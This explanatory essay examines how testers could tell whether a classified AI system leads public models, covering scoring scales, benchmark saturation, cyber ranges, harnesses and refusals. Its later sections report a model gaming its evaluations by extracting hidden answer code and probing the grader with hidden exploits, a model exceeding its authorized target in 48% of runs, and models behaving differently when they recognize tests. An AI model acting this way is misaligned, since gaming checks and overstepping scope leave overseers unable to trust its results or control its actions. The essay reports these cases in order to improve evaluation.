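If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the question. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.) CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds.

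On that scale, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means that its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 5% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 43% chance. Unlike a gap in raw scores, the lead in points stays the same as tasks get harder, as long as the formula fits the data.

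The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of its predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. A public tester and a government tester who fit their own scales will almost certainly end up with different zero points. A score of 1.2 on the classified scale could therefore mean higher or lower ability than a score of 1.7 on the public one.

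Anchor items, which are questions that both groups of systems have answered, can connect the two scales. In an invented example, the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the public scale and −0.5 on the classified scale. Because the questions are the same, the difference must come from where each scale sets its zero, so adding 1.0 to every classified score converts it to the public scale. A government system with an ability of 1.2 on the classified scale is then at 2.2 on the public scale. If the best public model is at 1.7, the government leads by 0.5.

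On a hard task with a difficulty of 2.0, the government system would succeed 55% of the time and the public model 43%. That advantage is real but not qualitative. A lead of 0.5 would be about 87 points on CAISI's scale. If GPT-5 was level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, they would have gained 87 points in about a month and a half.

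The calculation assumes that the anchor items are equally hard for both groups, apart from the difference in ability. If some anchors had leaked into the training data of public models, the anchors would be unusually easy for those models, and their average difficulty on the public scale might come out at 0.5 when it should have been 0.9. The correct shift would then be 1.4, and the government's lead would be 0.9 rather than 0.5. A leak on the government's side would exaggerate its lead, and an error of 0.5 would be enough to create the entire lead in the example. Testers can look for such problems by checking whether any anchor is much easier for one group than the other anchors are, but this requires permission to run the anchors on the secret system.

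### How saturation hides a lead

The same invented systems look almost identical on an easy test. At a difficulty of −2.0, the government system succeeds 98.5% of the time and the public model 97.6%. The lead in ability is still 0.5, but the gap in success rates has shrunk from 12 percentage points to less than one.

A tester could in principle detect the smaller difference by asking more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, with one attempt per question, each system would have to answer about 3,400 questions at the easy level. At the hard level, about 250 would be enough. Few benchmarks have thousands of questions, and a handful of errors in the answer key would obscure a difference of one point.

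CAISI's mathematics results show this with real models. On the 58 problems of SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%. On two other sets of school competition problems, both models scored above 95%. A tester using only these three benchmarks would have had no reason to think that Mythos Preview was stronger, yet it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

A perfect score is even less informative than a near-perfect one, because the formula can't set an upper limit on the ability of a system that answers every question correctly. An agency could truthfully report that its system and the best public model had both scored 100%, even if one was far ahead of the other.

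### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then runs models on them. It fits a curve to the results, with success falling as the tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The natural way to compare two horizons is as a ratio. A system with a 20-hour horizon can handle tasks twice as long as a system with a 10-hour horizon can. Many readers will find this ratio easier to understand than a lead of 5 ECI points, but it applies only to the kind of work tested. A 20-hour horizon in programming doesn't mean a model could replace 20 hours of an intelligence analyst's work.

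The time horizon estimate is reliable when the test includes plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The test has too few long tasks for the strongest models, because someone has to write each one and pay skilled people to spend days on it. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them, and a small change in the results can then move the estimate a long way.

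A rough calculation shows that one lucky run could double a model's estimated time horizon or more than double it. Suppose that a model's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, in line with METR's results, that the longest tasks in a test are ten tasks of eight hours each, and that the curve relating success rate to task length keeps the same shape beyond them. A model that completes seven of the ten has a 50% horizon of about 21 hours. With eight successes the horizon is 40 hours, and with nine it is about 103. With ten, these tasks would put no upper limit on the horizon.

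A secret system with a lead over the public frontier would fall in this range, so any estimate of its time horizon would be unreliable. Its testers could report a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", but two systems with the same lower bound might have very different time horizons.

Another option is to fix the length of the task and report the success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this for software tasks that take a person an hour. Models' success rate on these tasks rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. This method avoids guessing about longer tasks, but it will stop separating the best models once they all complete nearly every task in the set.

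### How one number can hide a narrow lead

A combined score is useful for following general progress, but it understates a lead in a single subject, and people who suspect a secret lead often have one specialty in mind. CAISI weights five subjects equally. Suppose a secret system matched the best public model in four of them and was 460 points ahead in hacking, the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A simple average would put it only 92 points ahead. At the pace of progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a lead of more than eight months in hacking would look like less than two months overall. CAISI's statistical fit isn't a simple average, so its result would differ somewhat, but it would shrink the lead too. If the secret system's strength were codebreaking and none of the benchmarks tested codebreaking, the combined score would not reflect the lead at all.

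The average can hide an important difference even within a single benchmark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a Chinese model from Moonshot AI on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32%, a little less than half the leading American models' average of 76%. But at the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models succeeded on 20 on average.

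The difference between 0 and 20 is much closer to a qualitative lead than the difference between 32% and 76%. But a score of 0 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 lacks the ability, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each of the 41 flaws would fail on all of them about one time in twenty. On The Last Ones, the leading models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

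UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's cyber scale, with a wider margin of error than the other models because the estimate relied only on ExploitBench. A secret system might be placed on a public scale in the same way, based on the one test result its owner was willing to share. That result could accurately reflect the system's ability to write exploits but be a poor guide to its other cyber abilities. For a claim about a qualitative lead, the most useful report would list success rates and the number of attempts separately for each kind of task and each level of difficulty, with the combined score and the lead in months as supplements.

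## Which tests could reveal a qualitative lead?

A test can reveal a qualitative lead only if the best public models fail it, and companies keep releasing models that pass. A useful test needs:

- room above the public frontier, so that a better system has something left to solve;
- answers that a tester can check without taking the owner's word for them;
- solutions that neither system could have seen during training;
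- enough attempts to separate a real difference from luck;
- tasks that resemble the advantage the secret system supposedly has.

All five are hard to satisfy at once. Tasks that public models fail take experts a long time to write and can cost a lot to run, so testers tend to have few of them and try each only a few times. Testers can prevent leaks by keeping the tasks secret, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that US agencies had until August 1, 2026, to establish a classified process for testing AI models. But outsiders can't check whether secret tasks are any good.

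### How quickly tests wear out

High-school mathematics still challenged AI models in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems meant to stay well beyond what models could solve. The best model at launch scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A score of 50% on an agency's system would therefore have been strong evidence of a lead in July 2025, but would have put the agency far behind by September 2026.

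The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of 50, after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in an answer key lower the highest score a good system can get, so they can hide a lead. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI funded the creation of the original FrontierMath problems. That doesn't show that OpenAI's models had seen any answers, but a tester who wants to rule out a leak would prefer a test that no developer had funded.

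SWE-bench Verified lost its value in a different way. It tests whether models can repair real faults in open-source software, and uses automatic checks to judge each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems with bad checks. A classified system that repaired every fault correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, and a public model that had memorized the expected answers could beat it.

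The benchmark had already become hard to interpret. In late 2024, AISI found that the best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a basic one. The gap later shrank, but AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses mattered less or scores were approaching the test's maximum.

Hacking tests have become outdated just as fast. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. Slater sells AI hacking services, so he has a reason to call the public benchmarks "useless", but AISI saw similarly rapid progress on its own tests. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

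By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest short-format tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was completing five of them, both under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. A tight limit leaves some room to measure improvement, but a model that fails with 2.5 million tokens may succeed with 10 million.

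### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Unsolved mathematics problems could reveal a qualitative lead because public models have not solved them and there are no known solutions to leak. With one attempt per problem and a limit of $300, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open ones on his website.

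The models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirms that the proof establishes the exact statement in the test, so nobody has to trust the model or its owner. The models work without internet access but can consult offline copies of 476,000 mathematics papers, all from 2022 or earlier.

Lean makes answers easy to check but much harder to write. Epoch AI gives the example of another Erdős problem, on unit distances, which an OpenAI model settled. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a solution and still fail the test because it reached the spending limit before finishing the Lean version. A secret system with extra training in Lean might seem far better at mathematics than it is.

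The official scores are also too close to establish a lead. If GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would have both about one time in four. A few more attempts would be much more informative. Testers could give each model five new attempts at a problem that Astra solved in all six of its earlier attempts. If Astra succeeded every time and Fable 5.1 never did, the chance of that split between equally good models would be 1 in 252. Fable 5.1's five attempts would cost at most $1,500. The earlier attempts couldn't be counted, because Astra's success in them would be the reason for choosing the problem.

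By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the set's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Future models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI can remove every problem solved before a model's training data ends, which would leave 51 so far. For a classified system, however, it would have to trust the agency to report that date accurately.

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI in October. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) attributes the proofs to an undisclosed model. This is probably the best public example of how a hidden lead could become visible. Epoch AI had spent over $220,000 on attempts with GPT-6 Astra and solved five problems before OpenAI published solutions to many of them at once. But OpenAI didn't obtain the proofs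 under Epoch AI's rules, and Epoch AI had complained in September that companies disclose little about how they get such results. If the undisclosed model had a thousand attempts at each problem, the gap between it and Astra could be much smaller than it looks.

The unit-distance result raises the same difficulty. In a statement quoted by Human Progress, OpenAI said it found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Outside mathematicians can check such a proof, but the proof doesn't show how many attempts it took or how much people helped. An agency that employs mathematicians could present their work as its system's, or its system's work as theirs.

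Epoch AI has a second set of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. A purpose-built program checks each answer, and the model doesn't have to write Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says each model gets four attempts with a budget of one million output tokens. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs and names OpenAI as the only buyer. A developer with its own copy can check as many private attempts as it likes, so a solution from that developer is weaker evidence of what its model can do in four attempts.

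Mathematics may also be the wrong subject. An agency that suspects it has a lead in codebreaking would learn more from an unsolved problem in that field, such as factoring a very large number. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors. But the agency would have a strong reason not to publish it, since people would stop using the codes that the agency can break.

### Simulated network attacks

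A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. It suits tests for a qualitative lead because testers can record whether an attacker reached the objective and, if not, how far it got. The 32 steps of AISI's range The Last Ones form nine milestones on the way to stealing data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

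The range provides the clearest public case of a restricted model ahead of public ones, because AISI, a government body, tested both on the same network with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic announced the restricted model, Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. AISI reported that month that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished the attack.

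In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had released that model in April, so the restricted model's lead at that success rate lasted at most 23 days, from April 7 to April 30.

That figure may understate the advantage Anthropic's partners had. AISI's first results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says that partners received the newer version and that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

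Public models caught up with the stronger version on The Last Ones too. In a report last updated on August 12, UK AISI and CAISI said that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, and that the most capable models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If those two models were public, as the wording implies, the lead at the higher success rate lasted at most about four months.

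The testers turned off the American models' safeguards for that comparison, as the threshold definition requires, so an ordinary customer might not have been able to repeat the results.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to show that a model cannot do something. A model with a true success rate of p fails all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 35% when p is 10% and about 5% when p is 26%. Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 is also imprecise, since the usual 95% interval is about 7% to 65%.

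Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. The models had three successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, each success would be as likely to fall among one model's attempts as the other's, and the chance that all three would fall among Mythos Preview's ten is:

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 0.11

Researchers usually want this number, the one-sided p-value, to be below 0.05 before they rule out luck. The completions alone therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. AISI also gave GPT-5.4 ten attempts, and it never finished either. If we group the two public models together, with no completions in 20 attempts, the p-value falls to about 0.03. Mythos Preview also completed more steps on average, so it probably was better. But the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence that public models couldn't do the task.

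The same test gives p ≈ 0.005 for the newer Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 against Opus 4.6's 0 of 10, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. It gives p ≈ 0.18 for Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5's 3 of 10. The partners' version may well have been ahead of the public one on this range, but these attempts don't establish that.

Testers could afford to run more attempts and to allow more tokens for each. A public model would have to fail 59 times in a row before a tester could say, with 95% confidence, that its success rate was below 5%. AISI puts the cost of one 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 59 attempts would cost about $5,000. More tokens might also help, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. If Opus 4.6 needed ten times as many tokens to finish, an attempt would cost about $850. Most companies could easily pay that, so a public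 model that fails at 100 million tokens might still succeed at a practical budget.

The Last Ones is a single network, so extra attempts give a more precise success rate on it but don't show how a model would do on a different company's network. It also has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower is another example of how little a single range can establish. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI learned almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

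### A harder range

Zero Energy, which AISI described in December 2026, comes closer to showing a threshold between models. It simulates a company with stronger security, and AISI didn't plant a route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts, the chance of so clean a split between it and an equally capable GPT-6 Astra would be about 1 in 4,400.

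The range still has weaknesses. A setup error let the models reach protected parts of the network sooner than AISI intended, and no human security team was watching for them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The result is evidence of a capability threshold between these models on this network, but it doesn't show that a model could break into any well-defended company.

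Solving Zero Energy, AISI's cyber range, would not show that a classified system has a qualitative lead today, because the public GPT-6 Astra also solves it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Testers can still compare successful systems by time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These savings are large, but they show a lead in degree because both models complete the task.

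An apparent threshold can also come from the harness, the software around the model. In an index by the US contractor Booz Allen, Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next model, Grok-4.5, scored 49. Only Mythos could break into the network without a stolen password. But The Next Web's article about the index is headlined *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. A tester who finds that only one system can break in should therefore try the others with a better harness before concluding that they can't.

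### Forecasts of future events

Testers could also ask both systems to estimate the probability of future events, such as a government falling by June. They would record the date of each forecast and wait for the outcome. The answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet, and anyone can check it later if the question was clear. Forecasting also resembles an intelligence analyst's work more closely than solving a mathematics problem does.

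The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening on the public evidence. A system that always says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one that always says 60% can expect 0.22. The first is better, but testers would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Questions about the same war or election are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

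Secret information is a much bigger problem. Suppose intercepted messages let the worse system predict each outcome with 95% confidence, and it is right 95% of the time. Its expected Brier score falls to about 0.05. That improvement is many times larger than the one from better judgment, and it could come simply from reading messages such as one in which a minister said he was about to resign.

An agency can also affect the events it forecasts. If it plans to shut down a hacking group's servers next week, it can easily predict that they will go offline. The forecasts would measure skill only if both systems worked from the same documents and the questions excluded events the agency might influence.

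Testers could get results sooner by asking about events that happened after a system's training data ends. But this brings back the risk that the system has already seen the answers, because an outsider may not know when a classified system's training data ends or what the agency has added since.

### Simulated intelligence and weapons tasks

The most relevant tests copy the work that a security agency would give its system. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes such tests, including identifying where photographs were taken and writing flight software for simulated drones.

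When models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometers, compared with 181 for Claude Opus 5 and 385 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. The best human players of a similar game had a median error of 151 kilometers. Mythos Preview's median error was about one-fifth of Opus 5's, but its advantage was much smaller in the share of photographs placed within one kilometer, at 23.7% compared with 18.0%. An agency that reported only the median error could make a modest lead look like a qualitative one.

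When Anthropic asked models to locate people from a week of their social media posts, the models' median errors were much closer together, from about 20 to 31 kilometers. Anthropic suspects that its privacy restrictions limited how well any model could do, in which case the test might also hide a secret system's lead. The posts had been public since 2010, so Anthropic checked whether the models had memorized the answers by giving them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. No model did better than always guessing New York City, so they apparently hadn't.

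The drone tests leave more room for a system to outscore public models. On the easiest setting of one test, success rates ranged from 5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for Opus 5, while on the hardest settings almost every attempt by every model failed. On the hardest setting of another test, Opus 5 succeeded 28% of the time and the next best model 7%. If a classified system reliably passed these hardest settings, that would be strong evidence of a qualitative lead in the tasks tested.

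These percentages rest on less evidence than they appear to. In the first drone test, each model made 60 simulated flights per setting, but the flights came from only five trials of 12, and within a trial the model kept revising the same software. If a model chose a bad approach at the start of a trial, that choice might cause many of the 12 flights to fail, so the number of independent attempts is closer to 5 than to 60.

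The ranking also depends on the task. Mythos Preview was best at locating photographs, but Opus 5 was best overall at flight software, so neither can be called ahead in intelligence and military work generally. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and a few competitors, using partly artificial data and no real aircraft. The simulations could miss a real lead as easily as they could exaggerate one. For example, a system trained on years of an agency's own aerial footage might be far better than Opus 5 at recognizing real vehicles but no better at finding them in a simulation with simple graphics.

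## What has to be held equal for the comparison to be fair?

A test always measures a whole system, made up of a model, its harness, its tools, its budget and the work of the people who set it up. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) therefore treats a score as a property of the model and harness together. If a government system outscores a public one, any part of the system could be responsible.

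### What can differ between the two sides

Each difference in the table can distort a claim that the government has the better model, and most can do so in either direction.

| What differs | The government's lead looks too large if | The government's lead looks too small if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | the tester picks an outdated public model | the agency's copy is outdated |
| Harness | the public model runs in bare test software | the government model runs only as a chatbot |
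| Inference budget | the agency spends more per task | the agency is short of computing power |
| Tools | only the government system can run code | only the public system can search the web |
| Safeguards | the public model refuses | the agency's copy still refuses |
| Secret data | the government system can look up answers | the test leaves out the material the system knows best |
| Human help | staff guide the system or discard its bad answers | outside experts do this for the public model |
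| Elicitation effort | testers barely tune the public model | cleared testers get only a few days |

A model's name may not fully identify what a tester ran. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, where the reasoning level sets how much the model thinks before it answers. An agency with access to that level could look twice as good as the public at writing exploits, even though both were using a model with the same name.

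Testers can give both sides the same budget in money, tokens or hours, but these limits are not equivalent. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of AI tests, calculates costs from retail prices, which an agency running a model on its own computers doesn't pay. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so a token limit that is ample for one system may be too low for the other.

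Tools are easier to equalize because testers can list them and switch them off. ARC Prize disables code execution and web search by default and says it will declare any exception. Secret data is harder to equalize, because a cleared tester could give both systems the same documents but could not match what they had learned in training.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to figure out how each one works by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is calculated by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

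ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results in two harnesses on the day OpenAI launched the model. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarizes long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

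Those two scores come from different reasoning levels, but that explains almost none of the gap. At the highest level, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above any of its Standard scores. The better result also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs it lists cost more.

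OpenAI had found the likely cause before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

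If an agency ran Astra with these settings on, and someone compared its 99.9% with the public model's 62.7% in the Standard harness, the agency would appear to be 37 points ahead with a model that anyone can buy. News outlets made a similar mistake with two public models. The Next Web admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was tested in the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% in that harness, so about 37 points of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

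A comparison can also mislead if the models were tested on different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's score comes from the public games, while the official leaderboard, which lists Opus 5, uses only private ones. It is unclear which model this favors, because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper and as harder in its testing policy.

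A harness can also contain human help. To show this, ARC Prize released one that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested those harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. On one unseen game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another it scored 0.0% both ways. If an agency's staff designed a harness around the tasks in a test, a high score could reflect what the staff knew about those tasks, and the system might fail at other tasks.

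### How much the harness usually matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Anthropic's Claude Code harness raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

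Other experiments found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the harness explained 0.3%. Both figures are small because most of the variation came from task difficulty and from differences the researchers couldn't attribute to any of these factors. Their relative size is more useful, and the model explained nine times as much of the variation as the harness.

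Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They kept the model files, computers, time limit and context window the same, so only the harness changed within each comparison. The harness and its fit with particular models accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average scores.

Stronger models may depend less on their harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that a more complex harness added 9.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified but only 4.1 to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses and found that better models' scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success, but not on another.

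The harness is therefore a good explanation for a secret system's small lead, but a weaker one for a huge lead. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to models of comparable ability, so it would not cover a government model far beyond the public frontier. The Astra result is still a reason for caution, since a harness that discards a model's own reasoning can lower its score by more than 30 points.

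### How the scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Two testers can reach very different conclusions from the same runs. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its software tasks in June and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests used to score its work.

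METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and its highest was nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in how METR treated the cheating. If an agency counted cheating as success and public testers counted it as failure, the agency could report a 24-fold lead with an identical model.

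An agency could count runs where the model cheated as successes in good faith, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that a hacking unit might want. But the model hasn't shown that it can complete software projects that take a person 270 hours, which is what the time horizon is supposed to measure. Both sides would need to agree in advance on what counts as cheating and then read the records of the runs, because a final score doesn't show how the model earned it. They would also need to use the same instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

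METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Someone with only a single score from a classified system would have much less to check it against.

Scoring is even harder to equalize when people have to grade the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's later tests of public models. One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If an agency's analysts graded their own system's reports and outsiders graded the public model's, stricter grading by one group could look like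 a difference in the systems' ability. The same people should grade both, without knowing which system wrote each report.

### When a refusal looks like inability

Suppose a public model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse half of them at random. It will solve about 30. An agency that runs the same model without safeguards will solve 60 and appear to have a system twice as good.

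Leaving out the refused tasks doesn't always solve the problem. It works in this example, because 30 successes in 50 attempts is 60%. But a model may be more likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. If it refuses the 50 hardest tasks and solves 45 of the others, it will score 90% on the tasks it attempts, though it could have solved only 60% of the full set. The agency's identical model would then look worse than the public one.

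Refusals are harder to spot in long tasks. If a model could complete every step of a 32-step attack but had a 2% chance of refusing at each one, it would finish only about 52% of the time. A tester who recorded only how far each attempt got might conclude that the model got stuck. To avoid this mistake, testers can read the transcripts and label refusals, wrong answers and unfinished attempts separately. Wang and colleagues found a similar distinction useful for harnesses, which usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

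The most direct solution is to test the public model with its safeguards off, but that requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual restrictions. Testers also need to say which version produced each result. For example, OpenAI notes in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that Sol was running "without production safeguards" when it went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs.

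### Uneven effort

Outside testers rarely have long to get the best out of a new model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. If an agency compares a system it has used for months with a public model that its staff set up last week, the difference in effort can make its own system appear to be ahead. Outsiders who test the agency's system for only a few days may underrate it, because they may miss abilities that its regular users know how to draw out.

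Some of these mistakes are ordinary setup problems. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the test with minimal software and 73.4% when they connected it fully. The first score alone would have led readers to badly underestimate the system. Developers' own tuning seems to matter less once everything works. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) estimates that companies' reported scores for Claude and Gemini models are 2–4% above the best results in open-source harnesses.

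A tester may also have to rely on the developer's account of how much effort went into elicitation. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said its assessment relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about that effort. A fair comparison would give one team the same number of hours with each system and record the scores as the team improves the setup. If either score is still rising when the time runs out, the team hasn't found that system's limit. Equal effort can't remove every distortion, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

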